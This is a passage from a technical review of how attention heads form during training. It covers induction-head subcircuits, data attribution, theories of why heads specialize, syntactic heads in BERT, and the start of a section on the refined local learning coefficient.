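| The induction head's attention pattern | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact. One attends to the previous token and copies it forward, another matches the induction head's query to the right key, and the third copies the attended label to the model's output. Earlier explanations focused on the first two because they assumed that copying the label was easy. The evidence for separate parts is strong for matching and label copying, because each formed more or less smoothly when trained alone. Singh and colleagues did not train the previous-token head with the other two clamped, so it is only an inference that it would also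 form smoothly.

Measurements on ordinary checkpoints would have missed this structure. When the researchers gave the induction head perfect attention in each checkpoint from normal training, copying also seemed to arise suddenly. In normal training, progress on copying depends on progress elsewhere, so its curve shows the same jump.

The subcircuits also help explain delays in the formation of induction heads. Adding characters to the task slowed the matching subcircuit but not the copying one, while adding labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the drop in the full network. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, although they did not test this.

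### More heads than the task requires

With all eight second-layer heads active, most became induction heads to some degree. Accuracy was about 98% with the strongest head deleted, and also with every other second-layer head deleted. Deleting any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference. The heads' contributions add up, so a researcher using a standard ablation would wrongly conclude that most of them do nothing.

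The extra heads mainly speed up learning. Singh and colleagues retrained the network once for each second-layer head, with the other heads in that layer turned off. Every head eventually learned the task, but later than the full set did. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first and strongest induction head in the full network, but the rest of the order changed. The head that formed second in the full network was the third slowest alone, which suggests that a head's development also depends on what the others have already learned.

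The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads are many-to-many. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and any one of them was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy. An induction head in such a network can therefore lose input from one previous-token head without losing its role. However, clamping all eight first-layer heads to previous-token attention slowed learning severely, possibly because some of them normally help with copying the labels.

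### Reducing the circuit to three numbers

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* analyzes a similar task mathematically. A prompt contains $N$ pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items again, and the model has to output that item's label. The transformer has two layers with one head each. It concatenates each layer's output with its input instead of adding them, so the two don't interfere. If items are vectors of length $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or about 115,000 for $D = 64$.

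The paper proves that training changes only 19 independent quantities, whatever the size of the model. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, each update uses the average gradient over the whole data distribution, and the data have no preferred direction. Most of the reduction comes from the last condition. Rotating all the items gives an equally likely dataset, so the average gradient must stay the same under the rotation. A square matrix that stays the same under every rotation and reflection is a multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves one number free. Position vectors allow one more pattern, because a fixed matrix links each item's position to that of its label. The allowed patterns give three numbers in the first layer, twelve in the second and four in the output.

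Only three of the 19 become large during training. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item attend to the label that follows its match, and one outputs the attended label. They correspond closely to the three subcircuits from the clamping experiments, although this architecture copies an item forward without having to learn to.

To test whether the other 16 numbers help the circuit form, the researchers held them at zero and trained only these three. The curves looked almost the same, and the induction head formed slightly sooner. So in this task, the induction head does not develop out of an earlier mechanism that later disappears.

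With only three numbers left, the paper can also prove in which order they pass a value of one half:

1. The output grows first. Untrained attention simply averages everything in the prompt. The correct label's share of that average shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, so the signal for outputting labels is weak and this step takes time proportional to $N$.
2. Matching comes next. The untrained first layer passes on only a faint trace of each label's item, again proportional to $1/N$. The two factors together make the signal proportional to $1/N^2$.
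3. Previous-token attention comes last and grows quickly, because the rest of the circuit can now use it.

The total time is therefore quadratic in the number of pairs, so doubling the pairs in a long prompt makes the induction head take about four times as long to form. The proof assumes simplified inputs and a target that is always the last pair, but simulated training followed the same quadratic curve.

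### Predicting the step from batch and context size

For language models there is no comparable proof, but Aoyama and colleagues found an equation that fits when the heads begin to form. They took the best prefix-matching score in each model, approximated its curve with three straight lines, and counted the first bend as the point of emergence. Across 35 models, the number of updates before that point was about

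$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the number of passages in each update and $C$ is the length of a passage in tokens.

For a batch of 16 passages with 1,024 tokens each, the equation gives roughly 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens, before the heads start to form (the numerator is about 574,000, $16^{0.37}$ is 2.79 and $1024^{0.62}$ is 73.5). The observed average over three random seeds was about 3,200 updates. With 512 passages per update, the equation gives about 780 updates and the observed average was about 810. By the equation, the larger batch cuts the number of updates by almost three-quarters but uses about nine times as much text.

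The reported correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts overstates the equation's precision. Both counts are multiplied by the number of tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so they would correlate even if the equation predicted updates poorly. Its predictions of updates for models left out of the fit are a better test, and there it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. The equation is accurate enough for choosing where to save checkpoints, but its exponents are not universal. Refitting it to a smaller set of runs with three seeds changed the exponent for batch size from 0.37 to 0.47.

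The equation leaves out model size, whose fitted effect was practically zero from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. But Aoyama and colleagues trained all their own models with the same peak learning rate, so the equation can't show what happens when that changes.

The effect of context length seems to contradict the quadratic result, since doubling the context in the equation reduces the number of updates by about 35%, while doubling the number of pairs in the item-label task quadruples the training time. But each extra pair in that artificial task is only a distractor, and the model still answers only one question per prompt. A language model predicts every token, so a longer passage gives it more predictions to learn from and more repeated phrases to copy.

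Aoyama and colleagues similarly suspect that finding the right token gets harder in long contexts. In some of their runs with the longest contexts, the heads showed signs of emerging later, but they did not establish why. If training is measured in tokens instead of updates, longer contexts already delay the heads, and doubling the context length increases the number of tokens required by about 30%.

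### How often and how reliably pairs repeat

Two properties of the repetitions in a text matter for induction. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. Reliability is how often such a repeated token has the same successor as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is followed by B again and the second E by F again, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the last F. Two of the four repeats have the same successor as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

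Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the word-pair statistics of a web corpus while controlling both properties, and trained 60 models on different combinations. A fairly sharp boundary separated the models with induction heads from those without. With frequency $F$ and reliability $R$, it runs along

$$R = 0.156\,F^{-0.378}$$

For induction heads to form, reliability has to be about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. Reliability matters more than frequency. A text with frequency 0.1 and reliability 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as one with frequency 0.9 and reliability 0.1, but only the first produced induction heads. This makes sense, because copying after a repeated token is a bad strategy if it usually gives the wrong answer.

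Other properties of the text mattered less. In fully artificial languages with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, which is near the boundary, induction heads formed only if the tokens fell into categories and a few tokens were much more common than the rest, as in natural language. Far from the boundary, neither property made a difference.

The boundary does not work as a threshold for ordinary text. In 64-token passages from the web corpus, frequency averages 0.17 and reliability only 0.07. Models trained on real 64-token passages formed induction heads, although none of the generated texts with a reliability of 0.1 produced them. This is likely because the generated text applied one repetition rate to every token. In real text, a repeated "the" does little to predict the next word, while a repeated "Zadie" is very likely to precede "Brandt" again. Averaging over all tokens therefore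 obscures the reliable repetitions that a head can learn from.

### Tracing a head to its training examples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for those cases directly. Their method estimates how a head would change if one training example counted slightly more. It adapts influence functions, a statistical tool for attributing a model's predictions to its training data, to a single head:

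$$I(z) = -\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The loss on example $z$ is $L(z)$, and $f$ measures how strongly the head raises the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences. All gradients cover only the head's own weights. The formula compares the direction in which the example pushes those weights with the direction that would improve induction. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss and corrects for the same push moving some weights further than others. Computing $H$ exactly takes too much compute, so the researchers approximate it.

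They applied the method to Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, retrained with frequent checkpoints. In the 14-million-parameter model, they scored about a million examples from the period in which the strongest induction head formed, then repeated the training. Duplicating the highest-scoring examples, about a tenth of the total, made the head form sooner, and ignoring their gradients delayed or weakened it. The same changes to randomly chosen examples had little effect. Previous-token heads responded the same way to changes in their own high-scoring examples.

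The retraining results are much stronger evidence than the scores alone, because they test what the formula only estimates. Adding or removing the examples changed when induction heads formed, but the models eventually reached similar induction scores, so no small set of examples is necessary.

Many of the most influential examples were highly repetitive: XML files, LaTeX source, program code, database entries and meaningless repeated strings. Repetition did not fully explain their effect, because control text with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences, and similar subject and predictability, sped up the head's formation less. Examples selected for one induction head also strengthened others, so they seem to support the mechanism in general rather than one particular head.

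The influential examples were spread evenly over the period, with no cluster just before the jump. In the 14-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues replaced the influential examples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential examples from earlier or later in training. These worked better than random replacements, whichever stage they came from. The induction score kept rising even when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples. A steady supply of ordinary text is therefore enough for an abrupt change, as expected from the three-vector model.

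Their runs also cast some doubt on the claim that model size is irrelevant. All Pythia models use the same batch and context size, but the head in the 14-million-parameter model rose between steps 1,200 and 2,000, while the formation period in the 160-million-parameter model ended before step 800. The timing study's result may not extend to models as small as 14 million parameters, since its smallest Pythia model had 70 million. A head can also start rising at the same point but take longer to mature.

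Chen and colleagues report that the changes to the data shifted the in-context learning score along with the induction heads, and they take this as causal evidence that the two are linked. But that score mostly measures copying, so the result adds little to the debate about few-shot learning.

### Why some heads weaken when others grow

The changes to the data affected heads differently in small and large models. In the 14-million-parameter model, no head's induction score changed by more than about 0.1, and most heads moved in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became much stronger while others became weaker. One head's score fell by 0.26, and it stopped behaving like an induction head.

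Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models have more redundant heads and can redistribute a job among them, but they leave the explanation open. The additive heads in the clamping study make it plausible that when extra data strengthens one head early, that head removes much of the error that would otherwise have trained the others. The next section covers this kind of competition as part of the theory of why similar heads diverge.

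A difference between two training runs is not enough to show turnover, because a head may never have acquired the role in one of them.

### What carries over from artificial tasks to natural text

These accounts mostly describe different levels of the same process. The three subcircuits explain why the gain is sudden. The timing equation summarises the effect of training settings but doesn't include a mechanism, and the influence scores identify which text pushes a head's weights toward induction. Influential examples are spread evenly through the data, which suggests that a sudden gain doesn't require a sudden change in the data. The accounts would conflict if it did.

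The dependence between parts probably carries over to language models. The closest test is the smeared-key experiment by Olsson and colleagues, which built part of the previous-token head's function into the architecture. With smeared keys, two-layer models went through the phase change earlier, much as the clamped networks did.

The parts of an induction head's circuit probably form in a different order in language models than in the artificial task. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* predicts that previous-token attention comes last. But in all four Pythia models that Chen and colleagues retrained, the formation period they chose for the previous-token head ended at least 100 steps before the one for the induction head. The order probably differs because attending to the previous token doesn't help with the artificial task until the rest of the circuit works,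 whereas in ordinary text, knowing the previous word helps predict the next one straight away.

Artificial data can influence heads even in models trained mainly on natural text. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract patterns from the 2,000 most influential examples for the 14-million-parameter model and write programs that generated new text with the same structure. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10% to 16% at all four model sizes by the end of the test period. In the 160-million-parameter model, text based on the smaller model's influential examples raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while text based on the larger model's own influential examples raised it only to 0.521. The generated text worked better than natural examples in small amounts but worse at 100,000 examples, possibly because it had too little variety.

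But not every regular pattern produces a matching head. Sabry and Belz, who increased induction activity by training on repeated random sequences, also trained models on sequences followed by their reversal. The second half was just as predictable from the first, but scores for heads that copy backwards stayed near zero at every model size. Ordinary text often repeats phrases forwards and almost never backwards, so the forward sequences probably reinforced something the models were already learning.

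## Why heads that start alike become different

Attention heads in the same layer become different because random starting weights make them slightly unequal, and training enlarges these differences when the model predicts better with heads that respond to different patterns than with heads that all respond to the same one. Two studies from 2026 work this out mathematically for a one-layer model. In that model, heads can also become different without improving predictions, and some roles can form only if there is enough training data. Experiments on the language model BERT, some of whose heads follow grammatical relations, partly support this explanation.

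### The symmetry between heads

An attention layer sums the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the matrices of two heads leaves the layer's output unchanged, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains. The architecture therefore doesn't reserve a role for any particular head.

If two heads ever had identical weights during training, a small change to either would affect the loss equally, so both would receive the same gradient and stay identical after the next update. Only an outside source of randomness, such as dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), could separate them. Developers avoid this by starting every head with different random weights. This makes the heads differ at first, but doesn't explain why the difference grows.

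Each head also has a symmetry that makes differences between heads' weights hard to interpret. Doubling a head's queries and halving its keys changes its query and key matrices but not its attention weights. Two heads can therefore have very different query and key matrices and still attend identically. It is safer to compare their QK and OV circuits, or their behavior on text.

### How a small difference becomes a large one

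Suppose the difference between two heads starts at 0.001 and grows by about 1% per step:

$$d(t) = 0.001\,e^{0.01t}$$

The difference between the two heads starts at 0.001 and reaches 0.01 after about 230 steps, 0.1 after 461 and 1 after 691. Each tenfold rise takes 230 steps, but the last one accounts for nine-tenths of the total change. On a plot with a linear scale, the heads would look the same for most of this period and then separate quickly, even though the growth rate stayed constant. If the difference started at 0.0001, the separation would happen 230 steps later but follow the same curve.

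This explanation for a plateau differs from the one for induction subcircuits, which get little training signal until their partners work. Here, a plateau can occur even if each head could do its job alone.

The difference between the heads grows exponentially only if the loss curves downwards in the direction of that difference. If it curves upwards, the heads become more alike. Predicting which differences will grow therefore requires a model simple enough for the curvature of its loss to be calculated.

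### A model with one relevant token

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analyse such a model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*. Each sequence has $L$ tokens, and each token is a vector of $D$ random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a hidden signal, and the model has to output that token. The signal combines $F$ fixed directions, called features, in proportions that can vary from sequence to sequence.

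Each of the $H$ heads is a single vector $k_h$. It scores every token by its dot product with $k_h$, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The model's output is the average over heads:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \operatorname{softmax}(Xk_h)^{\top} X$$

Here $X$ is the matrix of tokens. Unlike heads in a language model, these have a fixed query and copy the attended tokens unchanged.

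In the simplest version, the signal has two features. The first is always present with the same sign, while the second is positive in half of the sequences and negative in the other half. Every head benefits from aligning with the first feature, so they all do this together and stay alike. Finding both versions of the second feature takes different heads, because a head aligned with the positive version gives low scores to tokens with the negative one.

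In a simulation with two heads and 10,000 dimensions, the heads began to align with the constant feature at about time 1 and to separate at about time 10, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Separation takes longer because, when the number of dimensions $D$ is large, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction. Its initial overlap with the flipping feature is around $1/\sqrt{D}$, so exponential growth to a fixed size takes time proportional to $\log\sqrt{D}$. Going from 10,000 dimensions to a million cuts the initial overlap from 0.01 to 0.001, which lengthens the growth time by about half.

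Sagitova and colleagues conjecture that the separation time divided by this logarithm approaches the same value in every run as $D$ grows. If so, the separation would be a phase transition in the strict sense, with training time as the control variable. Their argument is heuristic, but the variation between simulated runs shrank as predicted.

### Competition and the order of features

The same analysis explains why heads move apart and not just away from zero. Let $m_h$ be the overlap of head $h$ with a feature that is zero on average. While all the overlaps are small, the loss is approximately

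$$E \approx E_0 + A\Big(\sum_h m_h\Big)^2 - B\sum_h m_h^2$$

where $A$ and $B$ are positive for sequences of at least three tokens. The last term lowers the loss whenever a head aligns with the feature, whichever sign it picks. The middle term raises the loss if the heads mostly pick the same sign, because they then all miss the same sequences. If two heads both move by $m$, the loss changes by $(4A-2B)m^2$. If they move in opposite directions, it changes by $-2Bm^2$, which is always a larger improvement.

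This is a precise form of the competition that might explain why some induction heads weakened when Chen, Luo and Pan strengthened others, although their experiment did not test for it.

The strongest feature separates the heads first because $B$ is proportional to a feature's variance. The next strongest feature then splits them differently. With two features and four heads, each head ends up with a different combination of signs: both positive, both negative, or one of the two mixed cases. If the features are equally strong, the heads learn them at the same time.

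So the heads specialize, but they don't each learn a single feature. Sagitova and colleagues found that heads tended to learn single features only with a modified softmax that normalizes attention across all heads together. Similarly, when the hidden signals were images of handwritten digits, each head learned a blend of several digits with standard softmax, while the modified version produced heads with recognisable single digits. How heads specialize therefore depends on the attention function as well as the data.

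Even in this minimal model, heads can change roles during training. With eight heads, the random starting weights can send too many to one side of a feature. Some of the misplaced heads later crossed to the other side, which made the split even and lowered the loss.

### Why surplus heads remain

Sagitova and colleagues removed heads one at a time from trained models with eight heads ($H$) and four features ($F$), rescaling the output after each removal. They could remove about $H-F$ heads, or four of the eight, without losing much accuracy.

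Training doesn't eliminate the surplus because a softmax head always supplies the same share of the output. When no token matches its vector, it attends to irrelevant tokens and adds noise. A fixed weight for each head wouldn't solve this, since a head that is useless on one sequence may be needed on the next. Two modified attention functions that let heads reduce their contribution on individual sequences gave lower errors. Performance also fell more in models using these functions when pruning went beyond the surplus, so they relied more on each remaining head.

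Language models have other ways to silence a head. For example, the head can attend to a resting position with a small value vector, or later components can filter out its output. Sagitova and colleagues point out that surplus heads are harmless in some other solvable models, so the noise is specific to this design, but the redundancy appears more widely. *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025) used the symmetry between heads to compress a one-layer model from 4,000 heads to 800, and the two versions trained in much the same way. Each head had only two dimensions and each token was a single number, so 4,000 heads were probably far more than the task needed.

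### Separating the amount of data from training time

In the model of Sagitova and colleagues, each update uses new sequences, so a longer run also means more data. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separate the amount of data from the length of training. They fix a dataset of $N$ sequences and calculate which heads minimise the training loss plus a penalty on large weights (regularization), regardless of the path an optimizer would take to this minimum.

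Their control variable is the number of samples per dimension, $\alpha = N/D$. With 2,000 dimensions, $\alpha = 3$ means 6,000 sequences. They let $N$ and $D$ both grow to infinity while keeping the ratio fixed, just as physicists study matter in the limit of infinitely many particles. Two sets of overlaps then describe the heads:

$$m_{hf} = \frac{k_h \cdot k^*_f}{D}, \qquad q_{hh'} = \frac{k_h \cdot k_{h'}}{D}$$

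The first measures how well head $h$ aligns with feature $f$, whose true direction is $k^*_f$. The second measures how much two heads overlap, and a head's overlap with itself gives its size.

In the earlier example with constant and flipping features, suppose regularization is fairly strong. Below a critical value of $\alpha$, the best solution has two identical heads that follow only the constant feature. Above it, the heads split, and each handles one sign of the flipping feature. Their overlaps with this feature grow continuously from zero, but both the overlaps and the test error have a kink at the critical value. This is a phase transition in the mathematical sense, because no single smooth formula covers both sides of the critical value.

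When the signal consists of several features of different strengths, each zero on average, the heads recover them one at a time as the amount of training data grows. They recover the strongest feature at the first threshold and weaker ones at successively higher thresholds. With very little data, they recover none, and adding data at first raises the test error because the model fits random patterns. Each feature needs at least two heads, one for each sign.

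Part of this order comes from the information in the data. Even an ideal statistical method that knew how the data were generated could recover a feature of strength $\nu$ only if

$$\alpha\nu^2 > 1$$

With 4,000 dimensions, a feature of strength 5 requires more than 160 sequences, and one of strength 4 requires more than 250. Halving a feature's strength quadruples the minimum amount of data. The attention model needs more data than this ideal method, but no optimizer can go below the minimum.

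Catteau and colleagues also found the cascade in a transformer trained to predict the next token in artificial sequences. The next token depended on three groups of earlier positions, some more informative than others. Models trained on more data used more of these groups, going from one to two to all three. This task has correlated tokens and a loss like a language model's, so the effect isn't limited to random vectors with one relevant token.

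### Heads that differ without specializing

With weak regularization, there is a range of $\alpha$ in which the two heads differ but neither has learned the flipping feature. A three-dimensional version shows how this is possible. A head's coordinates are its alignment with the constant feature, the flipping feature, and an irrelevant direction, in that order.

| State | Head 1 | Head 2 | Distance between heads |
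|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Differentiated, not specialized | (1, 0, 0.5) | (1, 0, −0.5) | 1 |
| Specialized | (1, 0.5, 0) | (1, −0.5, 0) | 1 |

The two heads are equally far apart in the last two rows, but only the specialized heads can find both versions of the signal in new data. The other pair has learned a chance pattern that new sequences won't share. In a small dataset, the relevant tokens happen to point slightly more in some irrelevant directions than in others, and two heads can lower the training loss by fitting different directions.

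This is the clearest reason to distinguish differentiation from specialization. Someone who tracked only the distance between heads would conclude that they had specialized at the first threshold, when they had only begun to fit noise. Replacing both heads with their average and measuring the loss on new data could distinguish the two cases. In the middle row of the table, averaging removes only the irrelevant component. In the last row, it removes the flipping feature, so predictions should get worse.

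When the noise-fitting solution has the lowest training loss, the heads need more data before they specialize, so fitting noise is not a useful first step.

All of these thresholds depend on an unproven assumption called replica symmetry. Catteau and colleagues use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that averages over random datasets by introducing several copies, or replicas, of the same trained model. Replica symmetry means that any two different copies resemble each other to the same degree, and it is unrelated to the symmetry between heads. Mathematicians have proved that the assumption holds for many problems whose loss has a single minimum, but the loss here can have several competing minima.

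The simulations support the assumption. Models with 2,000 to 6,000 dimensions, trained from ten random starts per setting, had the predicted overlaps and errors. But the researchers warn that the assumption needs particular scrutiny under weak regularization, where the noise-fitting phase occurs, so the evidence for that phase depends heavily on the simulations.

### How the data threshold relates to training time

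Catteau and colleagues also derive a direct link between the amount of data at which heads specialize and the time at which they do so in training. Suppose the loss on new data falls by $\tfrac{1}{2}Cm^2$ as the heads develop a small overlap $m$ with the strongest feature. The constant $C$ is the downward curvature. With a fixed dataset, the part of the training objective that depends on $m$ is roughly

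$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda - \alpha C)\,m^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of regularization. While $\alpha$ is below $\lambda/C$, any overlap raises the objective, so the heads stay at zero. Above $\lambda/C$, the overlap lowers it and the heads specialize.

When training uses new data at every step and no regularization, the overlap instead grows as $m(0)e^{C\tau}$, where $\tau$ is time. If the starting weights have scale $\eta$, the initial overlap is around $\eta/\sqrt{D}$, so the heads specialize after a time of about

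$$\tau \approx \frac{1}{C}\log\frac{\sqrt{D}}{\eta}$$

Both expressions contain $1/C$, so a feature with twice the curvature requires half the data and half the time. This proportionality is exact only in the limit of strong regularization and plentiful data, and the derivation covers only the first feature the heads learn. In simulations with 5,000 dimensions, the two predictions still matched fairly well.

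Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau but don't change the data threshold. Stronger regularization raises the data threshold but does not appear in the formula for time. A long plateau during training is therefore not evidence that the model has too little data.

### Syntactic heads in BERT

Researchers can partly check what heads do against grammar, since they have no list of a language model's true features to compare heads with. Linguists annotate sentences by linking each word to a parent. In "The cat chased small mice", the parent of "small" is "mice", and the parent of "mice" is "chased". Some heads in BERT, a model that can attend to words on both sides, follow these links. The unlabeled attachment score measures how often the word that receives the most attention is the correct grammatical relative.

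*Sudden Drops in the Loss* tracked this score in three training runs of the 12-layer BERT-Base. The score jumped during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the models became much better at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. The jumps remained when the results were plotted against the size of the weights instead of the number of steps.

The researchers then changed how strongly the heads followed grammar. They added a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. After 100,000 steps, the models had these average results:

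| Attention between linked words | Loss on masked words | Accuracy on grammar pairs | Score on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The study concludes that syntactic heads are necessary for handling complex grammar. The drop from 0.74 to 0.67 supports this, but besides preventing heads from specializing, the penalty discourages every head from attending to some of the most informative words, which could harm predictions by itself. The penalized models also scored well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so they must have handled some of the grammar in another way.

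Rewarding syntactic attention didn't raise grammar accuracy and made the other two results much worse. So a head that matches a linguist's annotation more closely isn't necessarily more useful to the model. Across normal training runs with different random seeds, the strength of syntactic attention didn't correlate with ability either.

The timing of the penalty mattered more than its brief benefit, which faded with longer training. Under the penalty, the models began to learn a different strategy around step 6,000. When the researchers lifted the penalty well before this point, the syntactic heads formed sooner and more strongly than usual. When they lifted it afterwards, the usual jump did not occur, and lifting it during the change produced the worst models.

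### What happens with less text

Catteau and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on the amount of data, training BERT-Small, which has four layers of eight heads, on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens. They used five random seeds per dataset size and kept the masked words the same throughout each run. From each run, they took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and measured its attachment score on 1,000 annotated sentences from the Wall Street Journal.

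Small datasets produced little syntactic attention. As dataset size increased, the syntactic attention score rose sharply over a limited range, along with abrupt changes in the loss curves. Results varied most between seeds near this range, as they might near a phase transition.

A low score for a model trained on a small dataset might reflect less training, because such models overfit early and their best checkpoints come after fewer steps. But the researchers also followed complete runs of 15,000 steps, and syntactic attention emerged abruptly only when the dataset was large enough. At 256 sequences per step, a model with 5,000 sequences goes through its dataset 768 times in such a run, so repeating a small dataset evidently did not make up for having less text.

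The experiment is weaker evidence for a cascade because the four most common grammatical relations all emerged at about the same dataset size. This is consistent with the one-layer model if the relations are about equally strong features, but nobody has measured their strength independently. Less common relations might need larger datasets to emerge.

The overall score is also only that of the network's best head, so it can rise without heads taking on different roles. A head that always attends to the next word would get some parents right, including the one for "small" in the example above. Scores for separate relations are more informative because different heads can do best on different relations. But they measure only where a head attends, not whether it improves predictions.

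### Data or optimization

Whether syntactic heads form in BERT depends on both the amount of training text and what the model has already learned, and the experiments separate these effects quite well. With small datasets, heads can fail to form for lack of data, however often the model goes through the same text. The penalty experiment shows that heads can also fail to form when text is plentiful, if the model has already learned another strategy.

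Slow optimization is a more likely explanation than a shortage of text for why BERT-Base took 20,000 steps to develop its syntactic heads. By then it had processed about 2.6 billion tokens, at 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step. BERT-Small developed syntactic heads with a dataset of at most 7.7 million tokens. The models differ in size and training settings, so they may need different amounts of text, but BERT-Base is unlikely to have needed more than 300 times as much.

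The same reasoning applies to induction heads in artificial tasks. Clamping parts of the circuit removed the plateau although the training task stayed the same, so that plateau must come from how the parts learn together. In ordinary language-model training, each step adds new text, so a single run can't distinguish the two causes. To separate them, researchers would have to train models to convergence on fixed datasets of different sizes and check whether the threshold stays the same when they change the optimizer. Catteau and colleagues have only partly done this. They still found the rise in syntactic attention when they changed the learning rate, but they acknowledge that the exact threshold depends on the learning rate because they select the best checkpoint.

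The BERT experiment therefore supports a data threshold for syntactic heads but doesn't establish a mathematical phase transition, because the theory's kink exists only in the infinite limit. Training larger models on correspondingly larger datasets could show whether the rise keeps getting sharper, as it should in a true transition.

### How far a one-layer model applies to language models

The one-layer results are most convincing as an explanation of how differences between heads grow. Symmetry between heads is exact in real transformers too, so the curvature of the loss must determine whether small differences between similar heads grow or shrink. Models also plausibly learn strong patterns before weak ones. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* reports that transformers trained on natural language learn simple interactions among tokens before complex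 ones.

There is also some evidence for a shared early phase. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* that in transformers without MLPs, the attention weights of all layers initially follow the same formula, which depends on statistics of the training text, such as which words tend to follow each other. The layers then develop differently. This resembles the way heads first align and later separate, but the proof assumes one head per layer, so it can't explain how heads within a layer diverge.

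The more specific predictions are less likely to hold for large language models. In the one-layer model, every head has an equal share of the output, and the task contains a few independent features. In a large language model, value matrices and MLPs can change what a head contributes, and language contains a vast number of overlapping patterns. The noise-fitting phase also requires a dataset small enough for the model to fit closely, whereas large language models are trained on much of their text only once or a few times.

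The one-layer theory's biggest omission is depth. A head can use the output of heads in earlier layers but not later ones, so heads in different layers aren't interchangeable. Whether a head becomes an induction head therefore depends on its layer as well as on small differences in its starting weights. The theory can help explain why one head in a layer becomes an induction head before its neighbours do, but not why induction heads develop in that layer.

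## Measuring a head's complexity with the refined local learning coefficient

The refined local learning coefficient (rLLC) measures how freely a head's weights can vary without raising the model's loss. The less freedom they have, the higher the coefficient. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to follow attention heads through training. An rLLC curve can show that a head is changing before anyone knows its role, whereas an induction score can only find induction heads.

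The rLLC extends the local learning coefficient (LLC) from a whole model to individual heads. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models whose parameters can change without affecting their predictions. Estimates of either coefficient are useful for comparing heads in the same model, or the same head at successive checkpoints. Their absolute values mean little because they depend on settings that can't be derived from theory.

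### From volume to complexity

Suppose training has reached a minimum $w^*$, so that no nearby weights have a lower loss. Choose a small tolerance $t$ and take all the nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $t$. They fill a region of volume $V(t)$. The LLC, written $\lambda$, describes how fast this region shrinks as the tolerance gets smaller:

$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0}\, \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

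In other words, each halving of the tolerance divides the volume by $2^{\lambda}$. Three simple losses with a minimum at zero show how this works:

| Loss | Low-loss region | Size of region | Halving $t$ divides the size by | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | Interval from $-t^{1/2}$ to $t^{1/2}$ | $2t^{1/2}$ | $2^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | Interval from $-t^{1/4}$ to $t^{1/4}$ | $2t^{1/4}$ | $2^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |
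| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | Disc of radius $t^{1/2}$ | $\pi t$ | $2$ | 1 |

Each quadratic direction adds 1/2 to the LLC, so a model with $d$ independent such weights has an LLC of $d/2$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing, and a quartic direction adds an amount in between. The LLC is therefore a bit like half the number of parameters the model effectively uses.

The LLC does not measure steepness, so the loss $100w^2$ has the same LLC as $w^2$, 1/2. The interval of $w$ that keeps the loss within a given tolerance is ten times narrower for $100w^2$, but both intervals shrink at the same rate when the tolerance is lowered.

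The LLC also has a meaning in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If we already know that the weights lie in the region for tolerance $t$, narrowing them down to the region for $t/2$ takes $\lambda$ more bits. With an LLC of 1, half of the old region still qualifies, so this takes one bit. With an LLC of 1/4, about 84% still qualifies, so it takes only a quarter of a bit. An LLC of 50 means that each halving of the tolerance takes another 50 bits, not that the head stores 50 bits of information.

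Urdshals, Lau and colleagues relate this to data compression in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025). A sender can transmit $n$ data points efficiently by first describing a model of the data and then encoding the data using that model. They prove that a code of this kind exists whose message is about $\lambda \log n$ longer than if the data were encoded with their true distribution. With an LLC of 50 and a million data points, the message is about 1,000 bits longer. The proof assumes independent data points and a model that can represent their true distribution exactly.

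### Estimating the LLC by perturbing the weights

Nobody can compute these volumes for a model with millions of weights. Researchers instead perturb the weights at random and measure how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

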